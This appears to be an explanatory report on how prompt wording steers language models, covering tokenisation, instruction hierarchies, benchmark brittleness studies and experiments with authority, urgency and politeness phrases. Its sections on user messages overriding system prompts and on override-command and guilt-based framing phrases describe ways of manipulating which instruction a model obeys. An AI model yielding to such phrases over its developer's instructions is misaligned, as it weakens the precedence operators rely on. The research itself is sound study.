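# How prompt wording steers language models: emphasis, assigned roles, misspelling and instructions about language

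## How the wording of a prompt reaches a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out requests. People use these models through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, or through other applications built on them. The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers. Two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words can get different answers, so users share informal tips such as putting the crucial word in capitals, saying the matter is urgent, or opening with "you are an expert". Some people also misspell words, by accident or on purpose. Changing a model's behaviour without retraining it is called steering, and any user can try it by rewording a prompt.

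It isn't obvious why emphasis, an assigned role or other changes in a prompt's wording should affect a computer program's answer. The possible reasons lie in how the program processes the prompt.

### From text to tokens to an answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, which completes it with "Austin".

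A language model receives a prompt as numbers rather than letters. A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a primer for researchers, gives the typical size of this vocabulary as 50,000 to 200,000 entries. The token's number serves only to look up its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training adjusts the embeddings until tokens that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings. The embeddings for "cat" and "dog" end up close together, and both are far from the one for "democracy".

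The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Some layers process each token's numbers separately, while others carry information from one token to another by attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In Barolo's example, the word "bank" starts with the same embedding in every sentence, but the layers change its numbers differently after "river" than after "deposited money at".

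In the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found internal activity that stood for Texas, although the word "Texas" appears nowhere in the text. When they suppressed the activity for Dallas, the model named other state capitals. When they swapped the activity for Texas with activity for California, it answered "Sacramento". So words in a prompt can act on the answer through intermediate steps that a reader of the prompt cannot see. (The method is far from a full account. Its developers say it gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.)

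After its last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a small research model gave "basketball" a 65% probability as the continuation of "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. A different pick early on can change the rest of the answer.

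Capitals and misspellings change a model's input at the first step, tokenisation. Most tokenisers treat "STOP" and "stop" as separate entries with no built-in connection, although a reader sees the same word with more emphasis. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, count up to six entries for a single word: lower case, initial capital and all capitals, each with and without a space in front. In a vocabulary that OpenAI published in 2022, they found 3,784 common English words stored whole. These words had 4.2 entries each on average, and 771 of them had all six.

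Each entry has its own embedding, which the model learns only from the places where that exact form occurs. The embedding for "STOP" therefore comes from text in which people wrote the word in capitals, much of it presumably signs, warnings and shouting. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) start from a similar hypothesis, that models learn during training to treat letter case as a sign of importance. If that's right, capitals carry emphasis because of how people have used them.

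Some tokenisers use the same entry for the capital and lower-case forms of a word. The one in the study by Ameisen and colleagues has a special "Caps Lock" token, so "DAG" becomes that token followed by "dag". Land and Meister built a similar scheme and trained small models with it. Their English and Russian models predicted text slightly better than models with the usual separate entries, but their Korean models did not. The scheme also changed how spaces are handled, so the gain can't be attributed to the handling of capitals alone.

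The misspelling "stpo" is too rare to have its own entry in a tokeniser's vocabulary, so the tokeniser splits it into fragments that do, perhaps "st" and "po". The exact split varies between models. Correctly spelled words can also be split. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) gives the example of "table" split into "ta" and "ble", from which the model has to reconstruct the meaning of the whole word. This is harder with "stpo" because the fragments don't spell "stop", so the model also has to use the surrounding text to work out the meaning.

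In *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), models generally did better across a variety of language tasks when the tokeniser split no ordinary word in the input. Part of the difference could come from the vocabulary rather than the splitting, because the words that get split are rare ones, which may also appear in harder questions.

### How a model comes to treat text as a command

After its first round of training, a model that receives "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers use instruction training to teach it to respond instead. They give it many examples in a fixed pattern, with one marker before the user's text and another before a good answer. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the resulting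 model as still completing text, but conditioned to complete anything between those markers with something that looks like a response.

The same technique lets developers rank instructions by who wrote them. An application's developer writes a system prompt, which comes before the conversation and is meant to take precedence over the user's messages. If a shop's system prompt restricts its assistant to questions about orders, the assistant should politely refuse a user's request for a poem. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's "chain of command", in which every instruction has an authority level and the higher-level instruction takes precedence in a conflict. According to OpenAI, a model should still pick up tone and style from hints in how a user writes, but should depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed.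 Under this design, an anxious or chatty prompt may change an answer's tone but should not change its facts.

OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not fully meet this target, partly because training cannot cover every situation and partly because models generalise from training in unintended ways. The system prompt and user message reach the model as one stream of tokens. The model has learned to rank one above the other, but no separate mechanism enforces that ranking. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that give too much weight to the lower-ranking user request, so that it overrides the system prompt.

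The ranking is also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that only a few message types exist and that all instructions within one type have equal standing. A user who makes five requests in one message can mark the most important one only unofficially, with capitals or the word "IMPORTANT".

### What a prompt asks for, and how it asks

To study wording, researchers need to keep the task constant while changing the words around it. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) does this by splitting a prompt into a directive and a framing phrase. The directive specifies the task, for instance "Describe only the benefits of autonomous cars." The framing phrase, such as "This is urgent" or "As your supervisor", changes the social force of the request but not the task. Earlier work often paraphrased the whole request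 to make it more urgent or more polite, so nobody could tell whether a change in the answer came from the social tone or from a task that had become more specific.

A framing phrase can come close to being a directive. In their experiment, Geng and colleagues put the framing phrase "Make this the sole focus right now" in front of one of two competing requests, where it specifies which of the two to carry out.

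Many directives are also metalanguage, which is language used to talk about language. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) counts an instruction as metalinguistic if it refers in any way to communication or to the linguistic nature of the input or output. "Tell me a joke" qualifies because a joke is a piece of language, while "What is the capital of France?" doesn't because it concerns only the world. By this definition, much ordinary prompting is metalanguage, such as "answer in one sentence", "summarise this", "use bullet points" and "translate into Polish".

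Schneider and Anastasopoulos distinguish this from a narrower group of tasks that ask for a description of how language works, such as a definition or a grammatical analysis, but they doubt that the line is sharp. For example, "proofread this paragraph" and "indicate the grammatical errors in this paragraph" serve nearly the same need, though only the second asks for a description. They also ask whether models perform better or worse when an instruction is metalinguistic, which is a separate question from what models can report about language when asked to analyse it.

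Most of the research on wording concerns four devices. The examples below apply each one to the plain request "Summarise this letter in one sentence."

| Device | Example |
|---|---|
| Emphasis marker | Summarise this letter in ONE sentence. |
| Framing phrase | This is urgent. Summarise this letter in one sentence. |
| Assigned role | You are an experienced lawyer. Summarise this letter in one sentence. |
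| Altered spelling | Sumarise this lettr in one sentence. |

An emphasis marker is any visible or verbal sign that something matters more, such as capitals, bold type or the word "IMPORTANT". An assigned role, or persona, is an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person.

Assigning a role, more than other changes in wording, can change the task itself. In an August 2025 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the square root of 27 after a system prompt that began "You are a preschool student." The model replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. That reply fails as mathematics, but it is roughly what a preschool student would say, so the role had changed what counted as a good answer.

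### How to read an effect

In the square-root example, the model gave the correct answer, 3√3, both with "You are a graduate student" in the system prompt and with no system prompt. Someone who tried only the graduate-student version could easily have credited the role for the correct answer. The effect of a device such as a role is the difference between the result with it and the result without it, which is the baseline. Geng and colleagues use two baselines, one with no framing phrase and one with a nonsense phrase in its place, because adding any words makes a prompt longer, and that alone might shift the answer.

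Studies usually give effects in percentage points. If a model gets 50% of questions right with the plain prompt and 55% with the altered one, the effect is 5 points, even though 55 is 10% more than 50. No phrase can add much to a score of 98%, so a test on which models already do almost perfectly will show little effect of wording even if one exists.

Chance also affects test scores in two ways, which Wang (2025) separates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. A model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and the test contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. The choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation, or typical variation, of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions, so a gap of 2 is too small to show which model is better. Repeating the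 run many times reduces the first kind of noise but not the second. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such calculations, adds that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

Wang writes about comparing models, but the same arithmetic applies to comparing two wordings given to one model. On a test of 164 programming problems with scores near 50%, the two overall scores must differ by about 11 points to pass the conventional test of significance, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. Using the same questions for both wordings, comparing the results question by question, and averaging over repeated runs reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

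In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put 198 graduate-level science questions to two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and asked each question 100 times per wording. One version began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". On one question, GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 points between the two wordings. On another, it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. Gaps that large over 100 tries are not luck, so the wording did matter for those questions, for reasons nobody has identified. Across all 198 questions, however, the differences cancelled out, leaving no reliable overall difference for GPT-4o. A person who tried only one of those two questions would have been misled about how politeness affects the model's accuracy in general.

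In the same data, the measured effect of a prompt change depended on how answers were scored. Meincke and colleagues also removed the line telling the model how to format its answer. When a question counted as passed only if GPT-4o got it right in all 100 attempts, removing that line lowered the score by 8.6 points. When a simple majority of attempts was enough, the score fell by 1.5 points, well within chance.

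## Mass rewording tests: how much results move when only the wording changes

Meincke and colleagues tried only a few wordings on one set of questions. To judge whether a phrase helps, we need to know how much scores change under rewording in general. If a few stray line breaks can shift a model's score by three points, a three-point gain from "this is urgent" doesn't show that urgency works. To measure this background variation, researchers take thousands of test questions with known answers, apply perturbations (changes to the wording or form that don't change the correct answer), and see how much the results change.

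*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites two early studies in which rewording prompts had large effects. In one, which covered 6.5 million test cases, paraphrases changed the ranking of 20 models. In the other, the older open model Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points higher with its best wording than with its worst.

### What Brittlebench changes

*Brittlebench*, a Meta study by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (March 2026, revised October 2026), applied many kinds of perturbation to the same models and the same eight benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU (57 academic subjects), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), MathQA (mathematics), LogiQA (logic) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The other two, GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), need a written answer.

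The perturbations fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes: typos, missing common words such as "of", merged or split words, and extra spaces.
- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt.
- Additions: an assigned role, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases: GPT-4o rewrites the question with different words, with different sentence structure, or freely.

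Some of the tests add more errors than all but a few people would make when typing. In the main experiments, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, and each character has a 10% chance of having up to ten spaces added after it.

Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 multiple-choice questions altered by the four word-level changes most likely to do damage, and it flagged five, a preservation rate of 99.8%. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. The failures came from damage to words that carry the logic of a question, such as a split in "greater than".

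### How far the scores fell

The main experiments covered two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open-weight models, which anyone can download. GPT-5 ran with minimal thinking, as many testers do to save computation, so its scores don't show the best it can do. The table gives average accuracy on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, then the largest drop in percentage points within each group of perturbations.

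| Model | Original wording | Word-level | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

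Because each figure is the worst result in its group, it overstates what a typical change does. Claude's 6.5 points come from the random runs of spaces. Typos cost it 4.3 points, split words 1.9, and extra spaces around punctuation 0.2. (Newer models have not escaped the problem: *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 still loses accuracy to keyboard errors.)

The study's headline figure, a fall of up to about 21%, matches a single cell of the table. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, dropped from 43.5% to 21.9% when the prompt had five quotation marks at each end. Claude dropped 1.9 points with the same change.

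Paraphrasing barely changed any model's score except GPT-5's, and all three kinds of paraphrase slightly raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B. Romanou and colleagues caution that machine-written paraphrases may be easier for a model to read than what people write, because they standardise the language. Padding hardly affected GPT-5, but every other change lowered its score by at least 3.5 points, even extra spaces around punctuation. The uncertainty interval for its paraphrase loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points depending on how much weight each benchmark gets, so one or two of the six benchmarks may account for most of the loss.

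The additions resemble prompting tricks that users recommend to each other. With no worked examples in the prompt, neither the assigned role nor the emotional phrase raised the average score of any of the eight models. The role lowered the average score by 1.0 point for Claude, 4.0 for GPT-5 and 14.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt included worked examples, the role raised Qwen3 32B's score by 2.5 points but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's by 14.7.

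The damage from successive perturbations can also accumulate. When Romanou and colleagues applied two in a row to MMLU questions, Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell by as much as 45 points. Reversing the order could give quite a different result.

Scores fell most in programming. With word-level changes, the share of HumanEval tasks solved fell from 47.6% to 1.8% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 37.2% to 0.9% for Qwen3 32B. Both models copied damaged text into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the code could not run even though the intended logic was often intact. These results need more caution than the others because the check on meaning covered only the multiple-choice benchmarks, and spacing is part of the meaning of program code.

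### Whether rewording changes which model is best

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, so Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open-weight models before and after each perturbation. A single perturbation changed the order in 63% of cases. For example, Qwen3 8B beats the smaller Qwen3 4B by about 3 points on the original questions, but loses to it by more than 6 when quotation marks surround the prompt.

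The 63% excludes Claude and GPT-5 and includes every change of order, however small. A rank correlation shows the size of the change. It equals 1 when two rankings are identical, and swapping two neighbours in a list of six lowers it to 0.94. The average correlation was 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for padding with line breaks. Most perturbations therefore changed the ranking about as much as a few swaps between neighbours would, and padding reordered it more.

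Two other studies found more stability. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had a model write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 34 models, mostly from 2024. Depending on the benchmark, 15% to 30% of questions drew more than one answer from the same model, and most models lost accuracy. But on every benchmark, the models ranked in nearly the same order on the paraphrases as on the original questions, with agreement above 0.9 on a similar scale.

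*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ranked 15 models on summaries of legal texts under three prompts. Most changes in rank were among mid-ranked models with similar scores, and the strong and weak groups stayed apart. So a small gap between two models may disappear when the prompt is reworded, but a large one usually remains, at least if the rewording is the kind a person would write.

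### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

An average score can't show whether a model fails because a question is hard or because the wording threw it off. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by asking every question in many wordings and recording each answer as 1 (right) or 0 (wrong). They then split the variance, a standard measure of how much numbers differ from their average:

V(total) = V(item) + V(prompt)

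V(item) measures how much questions differ from each other in difficulty. V(prompt) measures how much the answers to a single question differ across its wordings. The brittleness score is V(prompt) divided by V(total), the share of the variation that occurs within questions. Suppose a model answers three questions in four wordings each:

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Share right | Variance within the question |
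|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When answers are scored 1 or 0, the variance is the share right times the share wrong. Half of the twelve answers are right, so V(total) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. V(item) is the variance of the three shares 1, 0.5 and 0. Their average is 0.5, so V(item) = (0.25 + 0 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.167. V(prompt) is the average of the last column, (0 + 0.25 + 0) / 3 = 0.083. V(item) and V(prompt) add up to 0.25, and the brittleness score is 0.083 / 0.25, or one third.

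The real score was roughly one half for most of the open-weight models and above one quarter for Claude and GPT-5. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variation occurred within questions, while differences in difficulty between questions accounted for most of it on the other four tests. Romanou and colleagues suggest that today's models have reached similar levels on MMLU and GPQA, so sensitivity to form is the main thing that still varies.

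A brittleness score of one half can suggest that wording matters as much as knowledge even when rewording leaves the overall test result unchanged. If we add a fourth question to the example, answered 0, 1, 0, 1, the score rises to one half, but every wording now gets two of the four questions right. The gains and losses cancel, much as they did in Meincke and colleagues' comparison of polite and commanding prompts.

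V(prompt) is also an upper bound on the effect of wording, because Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once. A model that guesses at question 2 regardless of the wording could easily produce 1, 0, 1, 0. One run per wording can't separate that guesswork from real sensitivity, so V(prompt) includes both. Separating them would take a third term for run-to-run variation, which can only be estimated from repeated runs. Romanou and colleagues assume this term is small because they ran Claude at a temperature of zero, which makes the software pick the most likely token every time. That may be optimistic. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work in which accuracy at that setting still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to nine points.

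*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) does include repeated runs. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in how original the models' ideas were, and run-to-run variation for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and run-to-run variation for 34%. Without the repeated runs, some of that 34% could have been mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

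The brittleness score also depends on which perturbations it includes. Harsher typos would raise it for every model. Researchers can use it to rank models tested on the same perturbations, but it isn't a fixed property of a model.

### How scoring can create sensitivity

Messing measured how much of the uncertainty in an average MMLU score comes from the wording. The average ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Wording accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty, and the choice of questions accounted for about 80%. Messing left out a fifth wording that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter. Many replies to it broke off before reaching an answer, and counting them as wrong would have raised wording's share of the uncertainty to 70%.

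Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity arises in this way. Testers have often scored replies with software that doesn't account for meaning. Some programs check for an exact pattern. Others count matching words, so "Fifty years" earns only half credit when the expected answer is "50 years". On multiple-choice tests, many programs don't use a written reply and instead count the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer.

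Hua and colleagues gave seven models six benchmarks, each in 12 versions. They scored the results twice, once with the usual software and once with another language model as judge. The judge saw the question and decided whether the model's reply matched the correct answer. Under the usual scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions of ARC, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Switching to the judge also raised the average rank correlation between versions, for the four open models, from 0.30 to 0.92.

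Automatic scoring gave rankings as stable as the judge's on a mathematics benchmark where the software could recognise equivalent formulas, so the problem is not automatic scoring in itself. The judge also cut the standard deviation for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat from 14 points to 2, so the greater stability is not just a result of using newer models.

The change of scoring may not explain all of the added stability on the multiple-choice tests, because it also changed how the model answered. The usual software compared probabilities, while the judge read an answer that the model had written out, and letting the model write may account for some of the stability. The judge could also be biased. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge is itself a model with a prompt, so researchers must measure its sensitivity rather than assume it has none. This risk looks small in the study that changed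 the scoring, because a second judge gave nearly the same results on ARC, and three students who marked 3,600 of the answers by hand mostly agreed with the judge.

The students' marks also show that some sensitivity to wording remains. On a sample of 50 GPQA questions, Gemma-2 was either right in all 12 versions or wrong in all 12 only 52% of the time, compared with 86% on ARC. Average scores were steady, but on hard questions many individual answers still changed between right and wrong.

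### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they mostly changed different things. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions around a multiple-choice question and relabelled the options, for example from letters to numbers, but did not change the question itself. The largest losses in *Brittlebench* came from damaged spelling and spacing inside the question and from stray symbols around it. The studies are most comparable on clean rewording, and there they largely agree. Paraphrases lowered the scores of seven of the eight *Brittlebench* models by about a point or less. The studies also agree that single answers on GPQA flip easily.

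Some of the *Brittlebench* losses look like the scoring problem that Hua and colleagues describe. Romanou and colleagues let a model reason freely, but their software counted only a letter placed inside a special answer tag. When the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options, most likely because many replies contained no answer the software could find. Such replies would still fail in an application that reads them automatically, but the score is a poor measure of whether the model knew the answers.

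Scoring doesn't explain everything, though. In a separate analysis, Romanou and colleagues gave Claude questions with typos, missing words or extra spaces and excluded those where the software couldn't extract an answer. Claude's accuracy still fell, from 92.0% to 89.2%. Asking it to reason step by step first made it more accurate overall but reduced the loss only from 2.8 points to 2.4. GPT-5, used as a judge, also rated Claude's reasoning lower when the text was damaged.

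Memorisation may explain another part of the losses. All these benchmarks are public, so models may have been trained on the original questions. A model that has memorised the exact text of a question will do worse on any rewording, even one that would make no difference on a new question. Lunardi and colleagues suspect memorisation because losses in their study tended to be more common on older benchmarks, though with only six benchmarks the trend could be due to chance.

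For a strong model on a large test, ordinary rewording that leaves the answer format alone seems to move the average score by a point or two. Claude's scores on three paraphrased versions were all within 0.4 points of its original score, and the scores for Messing's four wordings spanned 1.4 points. GPT-5 with minimal thinking is the exception, at 5.7 points. So a one-point gain over a single plain prompt is not good evidence that a particular phrase helps, because a neutral rewording might produce the same gain. A ten-point gain would be stronger evidence, provided that the phrase didn't just make the answers easier for the software to read.

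### Whether people are just as sensitive

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend on how a question is worded. If people's answers shift as much as models' do, a model's sensitivity might just reflect how language works. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) compared the two on tasks with no single right answer, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. They gave the same reworded instructions to five open models and to people recruited online. Ten people judged each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. Each model answered 100 times.

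For every rewording, Li and colleagues calculated how far the spread of answers moved from the spread under the basic instructions, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. This doesn't show that people are more sensitive to wording, because ten people will differ from another ten even under identical instructions, which raises the human figure. The variation in distance from one rewording to another is more informative. Its standard deviation was only 0.03 for people but 0.14 for models, so some rewordings barely changed the models' answers and others changed them a lot.

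In significance tests, using a different set of labels shifted people's answers by more than chance would explain in both tasks. It also strongly shifted the models' answers. This is unsurprising, since new options slightly change the question. Defining the task and its labels, or asking people to state their confidence, also significantly shifted their offensiveness ratings.

Some of the more superficial changes affected people's answers. Reversing the order of the labels shifted their offensiveness ratings, though shuffling the emotion labels had no detectable effect. A typo in the labels shifted their choice of emotion but not their offensiveness ratings. Li and colleagues still conclude that people withstand both kinds of change better than models do. Some of the models' shifts were large. Reversing the label order moved the offensiveness ratings of Llama 3.3 70B by 0.18 and those of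 Mixtral 8x7B by 0.48.

Two of the rewordings, putting the labels in capitals and asking for care, resemble ways people add emphasis. Capitals had no detectable effect on people in either task, although with ten people per text, the study could have missed a small one. Among the models, capitals moved the offensiveness ratings of Llama 3.3 70B by 0.11 and those of Falcon3 7B, a much smaller model, by 0.45. In the emotion task, the request to be careful shifted people's answers but moved the models' answers by less than 0.1. The human result was barely significant, and with 18 such tests in the study, chance alone would produce about one result like it.

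## Controlled experiments with urgency, authority, politeness and threats

Ordinary rewording changes a strong model's average score by a point or two, so a phrase such as "this is urgent" must change the score by more than that before anyone can say it works. Some people add urgency or authority to make a model prioritize one request over another. Others add a polite word, a threat or a promised tip in the hope of getting a more accurate answer. Experiments have found large effects on priority, but mostly small and unstable effects on accuracy.

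### Two requests that cannot both be obeyed

Current models carry out most simple requests anyway, so a framing phrase has little room to raise compliance. Geng and colleagues therefore gave models two harmless but contradictory directives and recorded which one the models followed. In one pair, one directive was to write a paragraph arguing that remote work improves team productivity, and the other was to write a paragraph arguing that it reduces productivity, both without mentioning opposing views. In another pair, one directive was to write a summary using only bullet points, and the other was to write it as a single paragraph with no bullet points.

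Every prompt had the same structure: one directive, then a framing phrase, then the other directive. There were 50 pairs, all written by people, and each pair ran in both orders so that a model's liking for, say, bullet points would cancel out. The 400 framing phrases were 3 to 19 words long and covered 13 strategies, with about 30 phrases for each. The strategies fall into four groups:

| Group | Strategies | Example |
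|---|---|---|
| Authority | Backing from above, claims of status, override commands | "This request has executive sponsorship." |
| Social obligation | Returning a favour, rapport, consistency, what others do | "We've developed such a good working dynamic." |
| Emotion | Distress and urgency, guilt, appeals to ethics | "In crisis mode - need help right now" |
| Story | Role-play, hypotheticals, a background that justifies the request | "In this speculative scenario for my philosophy paper" |

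Geng and colleagues left out threats because they often make a model refuse.

The experiment covered five open models: Kimi-K2, two Qwen3 models and two Mistral models. A sixth model sorted the replies by whether they followed only the framed directive, only the other one, both or neither. Its labels matched human labels on all 200 replies in a sample.

One baseline used the same pairs with no phrase, and the other replaced the phrase with meaningless "lorem ipsum" text of matching length. The table shows the average percentage of each kind of reply across the five models.

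| Text before the second directive | Second directive only | First directive only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 9.0 | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| Nonsense | 26.3 | 30.3 | 42.3 | 1.0 |
| Story | 37.8 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 0.6 |
| Emotion | 44.6 | 23.4 | 30.4 | 1.6 |
| Social obligation | 45.4 | 26.3 | 27.3 | 0.9 |
| Authority | 55.1 | 21.6 | 21.8 | 1.6 |

### How much of the gain comes from meaning

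With no phrase, the models usually tried to satisfy both directives, for instance by writing both paragraphs. An authority phrase raised the share of replies that followed only the framed directive from 3.8% to 55.1%, a gain of 51.3 points. But nonsense in the same place raised it to 26.3%, so 22.5 points of that gain didn't depend on the phrase's meaning. The remaining 28.8 points better estimate the effect of authority phrases. The same subtraction leaves 19.1 points for social obligation, 18.3 for emotion (which includes urgency) and 11.5 for story.

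The nonsense text also raised the share of replies that followed only the first directive, from 9.0% to 30.3%. So it mainly stopped the models from combining the two requests, without making them favour the second directive, which it preceded. Authority phrases did make the models favour the second directive, which 72% of single-directive replies followed after an authority phrase, compared with 46% after nonsense text.

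The nonsense effect reached 42.1% in both Qwen models, which sometimes copied the filler into their replies as labels or section markers, but only 12.0% in Kimi-K2. The effect of authority phrases was therefore 38.2 points larger than that of nonsense in Kimi-K2, compared with 13.7 points larger in Mistral-7B, the smallest model.

### Which phrases worked and which backfired

Of the 13 strategies, appeals to return a favour, claims of status and override commands were the most effective. Hypotheticals and claims about what others do were the least effective. The order was similar across the four larger models, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. It was less similar for Mistral-7B, which responded most to the story phrases. Geng and colleagues suspect that Mistral-7B's low susceptibility reflects a limited ability to pick up social cues rather than robustness.

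Results varied far more between individual phrases than between groups of phrases. With the ten most effective phrases, the framed directive alone was followed in 74% to 85% of cases. These phrases included "Make this the sole focus right now" and "I've been patient and understanding with you. Please help me now with". With the ten least effective, the rate was below 11%, less than half the rate for nonsense, and with several it was below 2%, lower than with no added phrase. These included "Please don't abandon me with", "I've built such trust in you. Don't let me down with" and a claim that 95% of AI systems handle such requests successfully. Geng and colleagues interpret this as resistance to guilt and manipulation.

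That reading may be right for the pleas, but it doesn't explain why the appeal to the user's patience did so well, since that appeal also relies on obligation. The "sole focus" phrase is itself close to a directive, so some of the authority group's lead probably comes from ordinary instruction-following rather than the social weight of authority.

### What position contributes

The framing phrase always came right before the second directive. Running each pair in both orders doesn't remove this limitation, because the phrase still attaches to whichever directive comes last. In preliminary tests, Geng and colleagues tried putting the phrase before the first directive, but it had very little effect there, and the models attempted both tasks in over 60% of cases. They chose the later position because it made differences between phrases visible, with about nine times the variance.

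The experiment shows that a phrase can promote the last request in a prompt, but not whether it could promote a request anywhere else. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their results mix the phrase's influence with recency, a tendency to favour what comes last. The nonsense control controls for the effect of having some text in that place, but it can't show whether a meaningful phrase works only there.

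The last request may not even have an advantage. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions on matters such as file locations and output formats. When both instructions were in one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first. When they were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did. Geng and colleagues' results without a phrase fit this pattern, since about 70% of the few replies that followed only one directive followed the first.

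If models normally favor the first request in a message, the framing phrases had to overcome that advantage, which makes their effect more impressive. Alternatively, any text between two requests may act like a break between messages and cancel the advantage. That would explain why the two requests came out almost level when the text between them was nonsense. Nobody has tested this, and Geng and colleagues say that finding a sensitive measurement that treats both requests equally is still an open problem.

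### Politeness and rudeness on questions with a right answer

Most people who say "please" to a chatbot aren't trying to settle a conflict between instructions, so other studies measure whether tone changes accuracy.

Meincke and colleagues compared "Please" with "I order you" and found large differences on single questions, but these cancelled out across questions for GPT-4o. The smaller GPT-4o mini was an exception on one measure. When a question counted as passed if the model answered it correctly in a majority of 100 attempts, its pass rate was 6.6 percentage points higher with "Please". The gap was 1.5 points or less when passing required 90 or 100 correct answers. GPT-4o's pass rate on the majority measure was 4.0 points higher with "I order you", but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

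A widely reported experiment at Pennsylvania State University seemed to find a clearer pattern. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) used ChatGPT's research feature to write 50 multiple-choice questions, with answers, in mathematics, history and science. They put each question to GPT-4o in five tones, from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", and ran the whole test ten times. Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% to 84.8%. *Fortune*'s headline began "Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy".

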